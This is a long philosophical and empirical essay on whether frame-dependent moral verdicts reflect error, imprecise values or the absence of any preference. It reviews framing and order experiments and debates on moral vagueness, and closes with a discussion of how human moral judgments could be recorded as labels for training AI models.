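Kahneman wrote about the disease problem as if the same diagnosis applied to everyone who answers it. McKenzie and colleagues showed both versions to the same people, and 71% chose the programme with the certain outcome under the "saved" wording, compared with 55% under the "die" wording. Only about 20% of individuals changed their answer. Some of those who gave the same answer twice may have noticed the similarity and wanted to look consistent, and the figures cover only the 53% of participants who passed a comprehension check. But an effect in the group average does not show that any particular member lacked a preference.

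The claim also has to be about particular pairs of options. In the earlier model, a person compared saving lives with avoiding harm, and their values limited the weight on lives to between 0.4 and 0.6. If they had no preference about such trade-offs, every weight from 0 to 1 would be acceptable. They would then never prefer the harmful act, however many lives it saved, and never reject it, however great the harm or small the benefit. Hardly anybody is like this. Even someone whose verdict changes with the wording when five lives are at stake would probably give the same answer under both wordings if the number were one, or a million.

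This makes the no-preference reading most credible for questions like Schelling's, where people have to judge an unfamiliar quantity and the wording affects how they apply a rule they already follow. Many of his students probably had no preference about how much the tax gap between parents and childless couples should grow with income, but they did have one about whether the rich should pay more tax than the poor, and changing "reduction" to "surcharge" would not have reversed it.

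## Observations that could tell the three readings apart

All three readings can produce exactly the same choices, so even a complete record of someone's choices would not show which reading is right. Other observations can help distinguish them, such as whether people will pay to choose for themselves or which answer they stand by after seeing both wordings.

### Three models of the same choices

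Take the earlier choice between act A, which saves lives but harms somebody, and act B, which does neither. When A's score on lives saved, *x*, is 5, a person chooses A whenever they put a weight above 0.5 on lives. Suppose we ask someone about this pair hundreds of times. They choose A 80% of the time under a wording about lives and 30% of the time under a wording about harm. Each reading can explain this:

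- On the error reading, the person's weight on lives is exactly 0.505. The wording about lives raises it by 0.025 and the wording about harm lowers it by 0.025. Noise then moves it by up to 0.05 either way, with every amount equally likely.
- On the imprecision reading, the person's values allow any weight from 0.4 to 0.6. The wording about lives leads them to use one between 0.48 and 0.58, and the wording about harm leads them to use one between 0.43 and 0.53.
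- On the no-preference reading, the person has no weight until somebody asks. They work one out from whatever comes to mind, and end up between 0.48 and 0.58 after one wording and between 0.43 and 0.53 after the other.

If every weight within these ranges is equally likely, all three models give the same rates, 80% under the wording about lives and 30% under the wording about harm, because those are the shares of each range above 0.5. Repeating the question wouldn't tell the models apart, since two answers to the first wording differ 32% of the time in every model. Changing *x* wouldn't either, because the models have the same weights whatever the number of lives. Only the random utility model predicted that reversals never quite disappear, but that was only because its noise had no limit, and an error theorist can assume limited noise instead.

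The models still differ on what the person wants. At *x* = 5, the first implies that the person slightly favours A, the second that their values don't determine a choice, and the third that they had no preference before we asked.

*Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation and stochastic choice* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2022) offers methods for identifying when we may attribute variable choices to indifference, indecisiveness or a wish to experiment. These methods can rule out explanations that don't fit the choices, but they can't distinguish between models that predict the same choices.

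*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a more general result about AI systems that infer what people want from what they do. It describes a person as a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those scores into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that connects the two, because we can always pick one that ignores the rewards and simply produces that behaviour. This is true even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

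Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour may not reveal what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and find that some absurd explanations are about as simple as any. For instance, the person may want nothing and just behave this way, or may want exactly what they do at every moment. Any sensible explanation also has a counterpart of similar complexity, in which the person wants the opposite and reliably acts against that want. These results assume a reasonable programming language, and the further claim that sensible explanations are more complex than the absurd ones is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they reason, which behaviour alone can't supply.

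Saying "I'm not sure" is also behaviour, so the tests below need assumptions too. For example, we might assume that people won't pay to choose between options when they don't mind which they get. That is much easier to defend than an assumption about exactly how far a wording shifts the weight someone gives to lives.

### What each reading predicts

| Observation | Error | Imprecision | No preference |
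|---|---|---|---|
| A small improvement to one option | The person favours the improved option if the two were equal | The person still favours neither, over a range of improvements | The response depends on whether the improvement catches their attention |
| An offer of "not sure" or a coin flip | People take it mainly when the options are nearly equal in value | People take it over a wide but stable range | People take it until they have worked out an answer |
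| A small fee for choosing | People pay unless the options are nearly equal in value | People refuse over a wide range | People refuse at first but may pay once they have formed a view |
| Both wordings side by side | The person stands by one answer, whichever wording came first | The person accepts either answer | The answer they stand by depends on how the comparison is set up |
| More time or expertise | The effect shrinks, if it came from carelessness | The effect persists | The effect persists, or the person forms a lasting view |
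| Later decisions | They follow the same value under new wordings | They vary inside the range and are steady outside it | They follow whichever answer the person gave first |

None of these predictions is decisive alone. For example, an error theorist can explain a "not sure" answer by saying that people can't always detect their own values. The results are more informative together, especially if the same people take several of the tests.

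### Flipping a coin between patients

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) gave two groups the same 15 choices between kidney patients, who differed in age, drinking and number of dependent children. The 60 people in the first group had to choose a patient. The 62 people in the second could also choose to flip a coin, and did so in 275 of their 930 answers.

If people flip a coin only when they consider the patients equal, we should be able to reproduce the forced choices by leaving out the flips or by counting each one as half a vote for each patient. Neither method works:

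| Answers counted | Share for the more popular patient |
|---|---|
| Forced choices | 83% |
| Coin flip available, flips left out | 89% |
| Coin flip available, flips split evenly | 77% |

If the two groups were otherwise alike, these figures imply that people who would have flipped a coin picked the more popular patient about 71% of the time when they had to choose. So they weren't just answering at random, contrary to what Converse's account of non-attitudes would suggest. But either a weak hidden preference or a set of acceptable weights that mostly favour one patient could produce this result.

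On one question, 35 of the 62 people who could flip a coin did so, while 54 of the 60 who had to choose picked the same patient. McElfresh and colleagues describe a similar result for two patients who were identical except that one had three drinks a week and the other had four. People overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker when they had to choose, but most preferred a coin flip when it was available. They seem to have had a view, and it may well have been that one drink a week shouldn't decide who gets a kidney. In that case, flipping the coin was their moral verdict. An experiment can't distinguish this from indecision if its only alternative to choosing a patient is a "flip a coin" button.

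In a second study, 132 people each judged 40 pairs of patients with the coin flip available, and 106 of them used it at least once. McElfresh and colleagues fitted several models to each of these people's answers. For 29 of them, the best model was one in which people flip when the patients' values are close. For 22, it was one in which people flip when both patients seem deserving, and for 30 it was a neural network, which predicts answers without explaining them. A model in which people flip unless one patient is better on every feature was best for no one.

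That last result doesn't count against the imprecision reading. Someone who needs one patient to win on every feature treats almost any weighting as acceptable. A person whose weights are limited to between 0.4 and 0.6 would flip much less often. None of the models includes a limited range of weights, so the study didn't test this kind of imprecision against error.

### Paying to choose

In *Consciously stochastic in preference reversals*, Shi, Qiu and colleagues (2024) asked 175 students in Dalian, China, to choose nine times between a 70% chance of ¥24 and a 25% chance of ¥80, with other questions in between. About half did not pick the same bet every time. In another part of the experiment, the students compared each bet with a series of alternatives, such as guaranteed amounts of money. They could pay ¥0.10 to choose or let a computer pick at random for free.

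This is a small-improvement test in which choosing for oneself costs ¥0.10. Compared with a random pick, choosing gains a person half the difference in value between the options on average. Someone with exact values should therefore pay whenever the difference is more than about ¥0.20, and leave only near-ties to the computer. But 65% of the students let the computer decide at least twice in one of the series. On average, they did so over a range of ¥1.35 in guaranteed amounts for the safer bet and ¥4.74 for the riskier one. Students who had reported being unsure over a wider range also tended to use the computer over a wider range, which suggests that many of them knew they had no clear preference.

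However, the ranges did not predict the repeated choices. If a student's ranges for the two bets don't overlap, one bet is worth more than the other on any valuation the student considers possible. On the imprecision reading, only students with overlapping ranges should therefore switch between bets. But 28 of the 56 students with overlapping ranges switched, and so did 60 of the 119 others, about 50% in each group. The value students put on a bet when they had to choose without the computer also often fell outside their range for it.

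Shi and colleagues conclude that the students' choices were partly random and partly dependent on the procedure. The dependence on procedure adds to the earlier doubt about whether the unranked zone has fixed edges. The experiment measured each range only once, so a defender of the imprecision reading could still reply that the measurements were too rough to predict anything.

People may also use the computer because they like to randomise. In an experiment by Agranov and Ortoleva, which Shi and colleagues describe, participants knowingly answered the same question three times in a row, and 71% changed their answer at least once. They can't have forgotten the question, but they may have wanted to spread their chances over both options.

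Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, tested this explanation with 900 people online. Participants combined two gambles in whatever proportions they liked, and later could combine that mixture with one of the original gambles. Someone who wanted the mixture for its own sake should keep it unchanged, while someone with a noisy preference for one gamble should lean towards that gamble again. In one version of the experiment, about 15% of the usable answers fitted a taste for mixing and 76% fitted a noisy preference.

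The 76% is less impressive than it sounds, because between 60% and 69% of random answers would also have fitted a noisy preference, depending on how we simulate them. It doesn't favour error over imprecision either, since a person whose acceptable valuations mostly favoured one gamble would also lean towards it both times. Participants could skip a question and accept a mixture the computer generated at random, but did so in only about 9% of the first set of questions. Adeney considers this a lower bound on how often people were unsure, because people tend to prefer answering to skipping.

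### Seeing both wordings

In studies of financial choices by Benjamin and colleagues and by Nielsen and Rehbeck, people often revised conflicting answers when given the chance. A revision is good evidence for a hidden value only if it doesn't depend on which version the person saw first and the person gives the same answer later under a new wording. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions can affect how people assess their own values. A confident defence of the answer is not enough, because choice blindness shows that people will defend a choice they never made.

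Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study is the closest moral equivalent. They tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each person saw two rescue problems, one about a disease and one about a nuclear accident. One problem counted lives saved and the other counted deaths. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the first problem counted deaths, compared with 32% when it counted lives saved. Among the others, the figures were 83% and 43%.

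Answers to the second problem were closer to an even split. Judging by the odds ratios that Schwitzgebel and Cushman report, roughly 60% of the whole sample chose the gamble under either wording when that wording came second. In the first problem, about 82% of the whole sample had chosen the gamble when the wording counted deaths and 39% when it counted lives saved. If half of the participants then repeated their first answer and the other half followed the new wording, about 60% would choose the gamble under either wording, even if nobody had settled on a view. The similar rates therefore don't show that seeing both wordings brought out people's real preferences.

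The second answers also help test the suggestion that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out that this reading should produce the same pattern in the second problem, which uses the same phrase. If so, they would also expect smaller effects among experts, who presumably know that the numbers are meant to be exact.

### Reflection, expertise and firm opinions

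Schwitzgebel and Cushman made half of the participants wait 15 seconds before each question, and asked them to consider arguments on both sides and think about how they would respond to other descriptions of the case. These participants spent longer on their answers, with a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case instead of 49. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign that this reduced either the framing or the order effects.

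On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), the average rating for diverting the trolley was 3.2 when that case came first and 4.2 when it came second. The rating for pushing a man into its path changed much less, from 5.5 to 5.2. One explanation is that most people's values determine a verdict on pushing but not on diverting.

Expertise didn't reduce the order effect either. About 40% of the philosophers said they had held a stable opinion about trolley problems before the study, but order affected them at least as much as the rest. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% gave the two trolley cases the same rating when diverting came first, and 56% did when it came second. For the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The order effect looks larger for the specialists, but the difference is not statistically significant.

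These results make carelessness an unlikely explanation. An error theorist can compare the effects to optical illusions, which don't disappear when we learn about them, but can then no longer cite improvement after reflection as a test of the error reading. The results fit imprecision and the absence of a preference about equally well. They also suggest that we shouldn't put much weight on people's own claims to have a firm view.

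Order effects are harder to interpret than wording effects because people may learn something from the first case. In *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, Rehren and Blunden (2024) review several explanations for the trolley results, including that people try to be consistent, treat the first case as evidence about the second, or transfer its causal structure to the second. If the first case is evidence, a person could have a definite value both times and good reason to change it. Wording is therefore the better test of the three readings.

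### Later answers that follow the first

If people construct a view while answering, their first answer may influence their later ones. In a 2012 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked philosophers about the doctrine of double effect, which says that using someone's death as a means of saving others is worse than causing it as a side effect. The doctrine was endorsed by 62% of those who had seen the diverting case first and 46% of those who had seen it second. This looks like strong evidence for construction, because the philosophers seem to have adjusted a general principle to fit verdicts that depended on order.

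The result did not replicate in the later study, where endorsement was 59% in one order and 62% in the other, but a different effect appeared. Some philosophers had judged pushing a man off a bridge, and others had judged dropping him through a trapdoor by pulling a lever. When asked whether it is better or worse to harm someone face to face to help several others, 32% of those who saw the trapdoor case said it was better, compared with 22% of those who saw the push. The philosophers answered both questions minutes after the cases, in the same survey, so the answers don't show whether a view formed this way would last or affect what anyone does.

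### What a moral version would need

The fee, the mixing task and the chance to correct conflicting answers all come from experiments about money. McKenzie and colleagues asked people whether it was reasonable to have changed their answer to the disease problem, but that doesn't show which answer they stand by. The moral evidence comes mostly from coin flips between kidney patients and from judgments of hypothetical disasters, where the answer has no consequences.

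A moral version could ask participants to choose which of two programmes receives a real donation: one that will probably help a few people a lot, or one that will help more people a little. They could give up a small part of their own payment to choose for themselves, or let a computer choose for free. Some people would refuse to pay because they don't want responsibility for deciding who gets help, even if they have a clear preference. To detect this, the experimenters could let another group choose for free and charge them for using the computer. They should also offer separate answers for "the options are equally good", "I can't rank them" and "chance would be fairer", although people may not always tell these apart.

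The experiment would need several sessions with the same people, beginning with the earlier proposal to measure each person's unranked zone before looking for reversals:

1. Under one wording, researchers measure the range of numbers helped over which each participant declines to choose, then repeat the measurement to find out how stable the range is.
2. Some weeks later, participants see both wordings several times each, with numbers inside and outside that range.
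3. Researchers show participants their conflicting answers in a random order, and ask whether they stand by one, either or neither.
4. After another month, participants make a final donation under a wording they haven't seen before.

The error reading would gain support if people paid for the chance to choose, settled on the same answer whichever wording they saw first, and followed it in the final donation. The imprecision reading would require reversals to stay within the range from the first session and people to keep accepting either answer after seeing both. A final donation that depended on which wording a person saw first would suggest that they constructed their preference during the experiment.

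Researchers would have to analyse the results separately for each kind of choice, since one person could make a mistake about one pair of programmes and have no ranking of another pair. They would also need cases other than sacrificial dilemmas. Rehren and Blunden cite a review that found almost 80% of published studies of how reasoning affects moral judgment used such dilemmas, and many psychologists doubt that the findings carry over to everyday morality.

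## Whether the moral question itself lacks an answer

Suppose such an experiment found that someone's values leave two programmes unranked, and that they accept either answer after seeing both wordings. One programme might still be morally better than the other. To conclude that neither is, we would need an argument, perhaps this one:

1. People's verdicts on an act still depend on the frame after researchers have allowed for noise and for the known effects of wording and order.
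2. If there were a fact about whether the act is permissible, their verdicts would not depend on the frame.
3. So there is no such fact.

Premise 2 is false as it stands. Someone who adds a long column of figures from the top and then from the bottom may get two different totals, but there is still a correct one. Consistent answers don't show that a question has an answer, either. Schoenfield (2016), in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, mentions an apple called Kidd's Orange Red, whose breeder couldn't decide what colour it was. A shopper might call it red every time, but that wouldn't settle whether it is red.

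The philosopher David Wiggins proposed a weaker premise, that moral truths would lead people to agree under favourable circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) explains that arguments from moral disagreement to the absence of moral facts need some premise of this kind, because disagreement alone doesn't imply it. But the circumstances of an online survey about a runaway trolley are not very favourable. The philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study were better placed, though a 15-second pause for reflection is still far from ideal. Moral realists, who believe that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, can also hold that people can discover only some of these facts, in which case a lack of agreement about one act would prove little.

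### The case against trusting moral intuitions

Framing effects appear more often in arguments about whether to trust moral intuitions. *Framing Moral Intuitions* (Sinnott-Armstrong, 2008) argues against the view that some moral beliefs are justified without support from other beliefs. It starts from the principle that an intuition needs independent support if people form it in circumstances that make it unreliable and they ought to know this. Intuitions are unreliable wherever they are subject to framing effects. Moral intuitions are subject to them in many circumstances, and we ought to know that, so in those circumstances they need independent support.

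Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, explains why sensitivity to wording would make an intuition unreliable. Someone might call diverting the trolley wrong when it is described in a survey as killing one person, but not when it is described as saving five. Since wording makes no moral difference, one of these verdicts must be mistaken. This inference assumes that the moral question has a correct answer.

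Some philosophers don't think moral judgments are true or false. Demaree-Cotton notes that these philosophers could still call intuitions influenced by framing unacceptable, though not errors. But that is a criticism of how people judge, not evidence about whether the moral question has an answer.

If anything, unreliable intuitions weaken the case for indeterminacy. When a faulty thermometer gives a different reading every minute, we don't conclude that the room has no temperature. Similarly, if people's verdicts are too unreliable to show that an act is permissible, the fact that they keep changing is poor evidence that the moral question has no answer.

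### How often a framed verdict is wrong

Demaree-Cotton accepts Sinnott-Armstrong's principle about justification but objects that a framing effect alone doesn't make an intuition unreliable. Reliability depends on how likely it is that the person would have given the opposite verdict under another frame. If 90% of people call an act right under one frame and only 20% do under another, Demaree-Cotton puts this chance at 70%, which is high enough to undermine their verdicts, but most published effects are smaller.

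In one experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron, a man lies about a defect to sell his car. Participants judged his behaviour when the buyer was a stranger, an acquaintance and a friend. Of those who began with the stranger, 88% rated lying to the friend as worse than lying to the stranger, compared with 66% of those who began with the friend. Demaree-Cotton concludes that any given verdict had a 22% chance of depending on the order. Across 30 statistically significant effects from several studies, the average chance is about 20%, which leaves about 80% of verdicts unchanged.

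Sinnott-Armstrong has suggested that a belief isn't justified if it has a 45% chance of being wrong. Demaree-Cotton thinks that 80% reliability is probably enough to justify a belief until somebody finds a reason to doubt it. The more pessimistic view may come partly from the thought that if one frame can produce "right" and another "wrong", intuitions must be correct only half the time. That would follow only if the frames always produced those verdicts.

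One problem with the 80% is that subtracting one group's percentage from the other's gives only the minimum share of verdicts that would change, as with the other comparisons of separate groups. Between 22% and 46% of the verdicts about the car could depend on order.

The second problem is that the chance of a change is not the chance of an error. In the running example, 30 people always say "permissible", 20 always say "impermissible" and 50 follow the wording. If each wording appears equally often, the share of wrong verdicts depends on the moral facts:

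| If the act is | Wrong under the favourable wording | Wrong under the unfavourable wording | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| permissible | 20% | 70% | 45% |
| impermissible | 80% | 30% | 55% |
| neither | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the first two rows, the 50 people who follow the wording are wrong half the time, so they account for 25 percentage points of the average error rate. The rest comes from people who are consistently wrong, and we can't learn from a framing experiment how many of them there are. For the car, an average of 77% thought lying to the friend was worse, so 23% of the verdicts were wrong if the majority was right, and 77% were wrong if it wasn't.

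Demaree-Cotton's reply therefore succeeds against the claim that framing effects alone make most moral intuitions too unreliable. It doesn't show that these intuitions are reliable, because people who never change their verdict may all be making the same mistake. The reliability argument also works only if the moral question has a correct answer, as the last row of the table shows. If the act is neither permissible nor impermissible, every verdict is wrong, including those of the 50 people who answered consistently, and we can't infer the rate of error from the size of the framing effect.

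Outside the laboratory, several frames may influence the same verdict. If three frames each had an independent 20% chance of determining it, the chance that at least one did would be 49%. Demaree-Cotton acknowledges this worry but knows of no research on how frames combine. Framing effects may also be smaller in ordinary life, because most of the experiments use strange dilemmas about which people have weak opinions, and in other areas of psychology framing matters less when people hold strong attitudes. McDonald, Yin and colleagues reply to a similar defence of moral beliefs by the philosopher Joshua May in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* (2019). They dispute his estimates of how common the effects are, and argue that framing would be a problem even if he were right.

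### Looking away for thirty seconds

Some moral questions may lack an answer for reasons unrelated to framing. Schoenfield describes a father, Darryl, watching his two-year-old daughter play in a city park. He may look away for one second, but not for five minutes. It isn't clear whether he may look away for 30 seconds, and one second more or less hardly seems to change whether he may.

Suppose people tend to call Darryl's conduct permissible when they read that he watched his daughter for all but 30 seconds of an hour, but impermissible when they read that he left her unwatched for 30 seconds of that hour. What we can infer from this about the moral question depends on why the case is borderline.

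On the epistemic view, there is a sharp limit that nobody can know. If it is 34 seconds, looking away for 30 is permissible, and anyone who says otherwise is wrong. Frame dependence would then reflect ignorance, since people who can't locate the limit are easily swayed near it. But Schoenfield points out that we don't know how many stars there are, even though the number of stars isn't vague, so an epistemic theory has to explain why the limit is so hard to know. For ordinary words such as "bald", the philosopher Timothy Williamson argues that the limit depends on how people use the word, and a tiny shift in use would move it.

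Dougherty's *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics* describes two further problems for the epistemic view of moral cases. The view implies that a tiny difference can separate a permissible act from an impermissible one, which makes the distinction seem less important than we thought. It also implies that some moral facts are unknowable, although many philosophers think moral facts must be able to guide action. Hawthorne's *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism* (2022) defends the view and argues that several recent objections to it fail.

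On the semantic view, the problem lies in the word "permissible". Our use of it may be compatible with any limit from 20 to 40 seconds, so it is indeterminate whether the word applies to looking away for 30. Broome applies the same idea to comparisons in his account of unranked options. Frame dependence could then bear directly on whether the question has an answer. If people's use of a word fixes its meaning, and they apply "permissible" to an act under one description but not under another, this inconsistency may be part of why the meaning is unsettled. This argument also assumes that the meaning of moral words depends on such details of use.

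Schoenfield argues that moral realists should reject that premise. In one thought experiment, a couple is agonising over whether an abortion at 150 days is permissible. A linguistic anthropologist gives them surveys of how people in their community use the word "permissible", and they discover from the data that the abortion is permissible. Surveys could reasonably settle whether a man counts as bald, but it seems absurd for them to settle this. A study of framing effects would only add more survey data. Dougherty adds a related problem. If use fixed meaning so closely, two communities that drew the line in slightly different places would be talking about different things, yet they seem to disagree about the same thing.

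A realist could reply that small differences in use don't change what "permissible" refers to. Something else, such as the word's role in practical reasoning, must then connect it to a moral property. Schoenfield argues that if this connection still leaves the limit unsettled, the facts themselves must be indeterminate. This ontic view implies that somebody who knew everything and spoke a perfect language would still find no settled answer about the 30 seconds.

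In *Moral Vagueness as Semantic Vagueness*, Sud (2019) disagrees, arguing that the role of moral words in reasoning can keep their meaning stable across small differences in use while leaving it indeterminate which of many precise properties they refer to. This view requires many slightly different precise properties that "wrong" could refer to. Sud accepts that this may be unattractive, but argues that the stability of moral words gives realists no additional reason to prefer the ontic view.

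Schoenfield concludes that if realism is true and there is moral vagueness, then the vagueness is in the facts. Realists believe that moral facts hold however we conceive of them, so people changing their verdicts with the framing can't make those facts indeterminate. At most, the changes could be evidence that the facts were already indeterminate, but we would expect the same changes near a sharp limit that nobody could see.

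### Indeterminacy as an explanation of disagreement

Russ Shafer-Landau used indeterminacy to defend moral realism. Critics of realism ask why moral disagreements persist if moral questions have objective answers. In a 1994 article that Constantinescu quotes in *Moral Vagueness*, Shafer-Landau replied that some questions have no uniquely correct answer, so even ideal judges would fail to agree about them. Other moral questions could still have objective answers.

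We could try to argue in the other direction, that frame dependence persists because the moral question has no determinate answer. This works only if no other explanation is at least as good. In framing experiments, we already know part of the explanation, because the experimenters changed the wording and the verdicts changed with it. The three readings of the remainder explain why the wording had this effect without assuming anything about the moral facts.

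Critics of Shafer-Landau's proposal also point out that the fiercest moral disputes don't seem to be about vague cases, since competent people should notice that a case is borderline and stop holding confident views about it. Dougherty explains that some realists reply by distinguishing failing to agree from disagreeing. Two people who both think Darryl's case is borderline have not agreed on a verdict, but neither has contradicted the other.

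Constantinescu observes that a borderline case can make a person feel ambivalent, because there are strong reasons on both sides. Participants in experiments fit this description better if they say that neither answer seems right after seeing both wordings than if they confidently give opposite verdicts. But ambivalence isn't decisive evidence that the question has no answer, since a person may be torn over a question that has one.

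Realists may find indeterminacy harder to accept. Constantinescu argues that realists who take moral properties to be independent of minds and irreducible to natural properties can't accommodate vagueness without giving up another central part of their view. Some philosophers, such as Ronald Dworkin, avoid the problem by denying that moral questions can be indeterminate at all.

### When moral truth depends on reflection

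If moral truth depends on what people would accept after reflection, verdicts that still change with framing after that reflection could affect the moral facts themselves, because there may be nothing else to settle the question.

Gamester (2025), in *Expressivism and Moral Vagueness*, proposes an expressivist theory of when a moral question lacks a determinate answer. Expressivists explain moral judgments as attitudes, such as disapproval, rather than as descriptions of a separate moral reality. According to Gamester, an act is determinately wrong if, for every reasonable inquirer, "wrong" is the only stable verdict they could reach through inquiry. It is determinately not wrong if the same is true of "not wrong". Otherwise, it is indeterminate whether the act is wrong.

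Suppose a thoughtful person could settle on "wrong" if they first heard that Darryl left his daughter unwatched, but would settle on "not wrong" if they first heard how long he watched her. Suppose also that no further information or reflection would change either verdict. On Gamester's theory, it would then be indeterminate whether Darryl acted wrongly.

A change of verdict during a short survey is not enough to show that a moral question lacks an answer, because the effect may disappear on reflection. Kahneman gave Voorhoeve the example of a man who was shot in the arm during a robbery at a grocery store. Some people read that it was his regular store, and others that he was there only because his regular store was closed. The median compensation the two groups awarded differed by $100,000. The two versions differ in a fact, so this isn't strictly a framing effect. But further research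 showed that people don't consider that fact a good reason to award more, so the difference in awards gives us no reason to think that the right amount is indeterminate.

Even on Gamester's theory, psychology alone can't tell us whether a moral question lacks an answer, because we also have to decide who counts as a reasonable inquirer. Gamester notes that many of us think moral judgments are better when cognitive biases don't affect them. If every influence of wording is a bias, a fully reasonable inquirer would be immune to framing, and frame dependence could never make a moral question indeterminate. It could if some influences of wording are acceptable, perhaps because each description brings out a real reason. We can therefore infer indeterminacy from lasting frame dependence only if moral truth depends on the results of reflection and reasonable reflection can leave the influence of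 the frame in place. The second condition is a normative claim, and Gamester accepts that judgments about what is indeterminate are normative too.

### Several endpoints or none

Many moral philosophers use a method called reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls introduced into moral theory. They work back and forth between general principles and judgments about cases, revising either as needed, until they are consistent and some support or explain others.

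Kahneman told Voorhoeve that he expected no uniquely reasonable way to reconcile conflicting moral intuitions. People build a system by suppressing some strong intuitions and relying on others, and the result depends on where they start and the rhetoric they use. He also said that the search for coherence "will inevitably fail". The first claim allows that there may be several equally good endpoints, while the second implies that there is none.

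Suppose reflection can lead to two equally good positions. One says to save as many lives as possible, and the other adds that nobody may use a person's death as a means of saving others. Both permit diverting the trolley, but only the first permits pushing the man off the bridge. If moral truth consists of whatever all the best positions have in common, then diverting is permissible and it is indeterminate whether pushing is. (What the bystander on the bridge should do is then a further question, of the kind that Williams, in *Indeterminate Oughts*, discusses.)

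That conclusion depends on the premise about what the best positions have in common. A relativist could say instead that pushing is permissible relative to one position and impermissible relative to the other. A realist could say that one of the positions is correct, even though reflection can't show which. So the fact that reflection can end in different positions doesn't by itself show that the moral question has no determinate answer.

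The endpoints may also agree on the verdicts that depend most on framing. Order affected how Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants judged diverting much more than how they judged pushing, but both endpoints in the example above accept diverting. A person could waver about diverting for years and still be certain to accept it in the end.

If reflection has no coherent endpoint, anyone who thinks moral truth requires a fully coherent system would have to conclude that there are no moral truths, even about acts that everyone condemns. They could avoid this conclusion by requiring only that the verdict on a particular act remain stable under reflection. Many verdicts might pass that test even if nobody could combine them all into one system.

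Framing effects give little support to the claim that there is no endpoint. Kahneman's reason for the claim was that some intuitions are too steady. He could not think of a sensible rule to justify his repugnance at pushing the man, but no rule or argument made the repugnance go away.

There is also little evidence that reflection can lead to several different endpoints. To show this, researchers would need to start similar people with different cases or wordings, give them a long time to reflect, and find that they still settled on different views. The order effect on philosophers' support for the doctrine of double effect looked like a first step towards such a result, but it did not replicate.

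## What to record as the label

Developers who want a model to learn from people's verdicts on an act have to record something as the label, whether or not the act is really permissible. They often use a majority vote or an average rating.

In the running example, 30 people always say "permissible", 20 always say "impermissible" and 50 follow the wording. If half of the answers come from each wording, 55% say "permissible" and that becomes the majority label, though a different mix of wordings could reverse it. Of those 55 answers, 25 come from people who would have said the opposite under the other wording. A random panel of five would reach a majority for "permissible" only 59% of the time, so two such panels would disagree almost half the time.

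Other labels keep more of what people said:

| Label | Value in the example | Reading that supports it | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | "permissible" | Error | The size of the majority and the existence of the 50 |
| Probability | 0.55 | Error | Whether people differ from each other or from themselves |
| Verdicts stored with their frame | 80% "permissible" under one wording, 30% under the other | No preference, though it is compatible with all three | A single verdict to train on |
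| Interval | 0.30 to 0.80 | Error or imprecision | Whether the range shows ignorance or a lack of any exact value |
| Third value | 30 "permissible", 20 "impermissible", 50 "unsettled" | Imprecision or no preference | Why the 50 are unsettled, and which wording moves them which way |
| Partial ranking | 30 rank "permissible" higher, 20 rank it lower, 50 rank neither | Imprecision | How close the unranked options are |

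### What a probability of one half can mean

A soft label is a probability used as a label. It suits the error reading, which treats the frequency of an answer as a measure of the hidden value. But very different groups can produce the same probability, such as 0.5 when 50 out of 100 people choose A over B.

| The 100 people | Share who change their answer on a retest | Share who choose A after a slight improvement to it |
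|---|---|---|
| 50 firmly prefer A and 50 firmly prefer B | 0% | 50% |
| Everyone's values leave the pair unranked, and they pick at random | 50% | about 50% |
| Everyone considers A and B exactly equal, and they pick at random | 50% | 100% |

The soft label is 0.5 for all of these groups. A reward model trained on it would score A and B equally, which accurately describes only the people who consider them equal.

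*Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) recommends recording both the probability and how uncertain it is. This would distinguish 5 answers out of 10 from 500 out of 1,000, where the standard errors are about 16 and 1.6 percentage points. Collecting more answers makes us surer that the probability is 0.5, but to learn which kind of group we have, we need to ask the same people again.

### How often annotators agree with themselves

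Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, objected to treating all variation between annotators' labels as noise, because people may really disagree, the question may be subjective, or several answers may be plausible. Plank also listed public datasets that include each annotator's label.

A person may still change those answers when asked again. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, asked 16 people to label 200 items twice, two weeks apart. The items came from four language tasks, such as judging whether a text is offensive, and earlier annotators had disagreed about them. People repeated their own label 74% of the time, while two different people agreed 67% of the time. Even the most consistent person repeated only about 82% of their labels.

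These figures let us estimate how much of the disagreement between people comes from individuals wavering. Suppose each person answers "offensive" with some probability *p*, independently each time. Then

disagreement between people = disagreement with oneself + 2 × Var(*p*)

where Var(*p*) is the variance of that probability across people. On the offensiveness task, two people disagreed 31.7% of the time, and individuals disagreed with themselves 25.6% of the time. So about four fifths of the disagreement between people was no more than we would expect between two answers from one person. The sample is small and the items were unusually contentious, but a soft label for them would mostly reflect wavering, not a population divided into firm camps.

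Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to sort items by whether people agree with themselves and with each other. If people agree with themselves but not with each other, the item is probably subjective. If they agree with neither themselves nor each other, it is probably ambiguous or difficult. Their test did not support this scheme. Two experts classified the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but they often disagreed, and their final categories did not predict either kind of agreement. Few researchers collect the data needed to improve on the scheme. Abercrombie and colleagues searched more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers and found only 56 that reported self-agreement.

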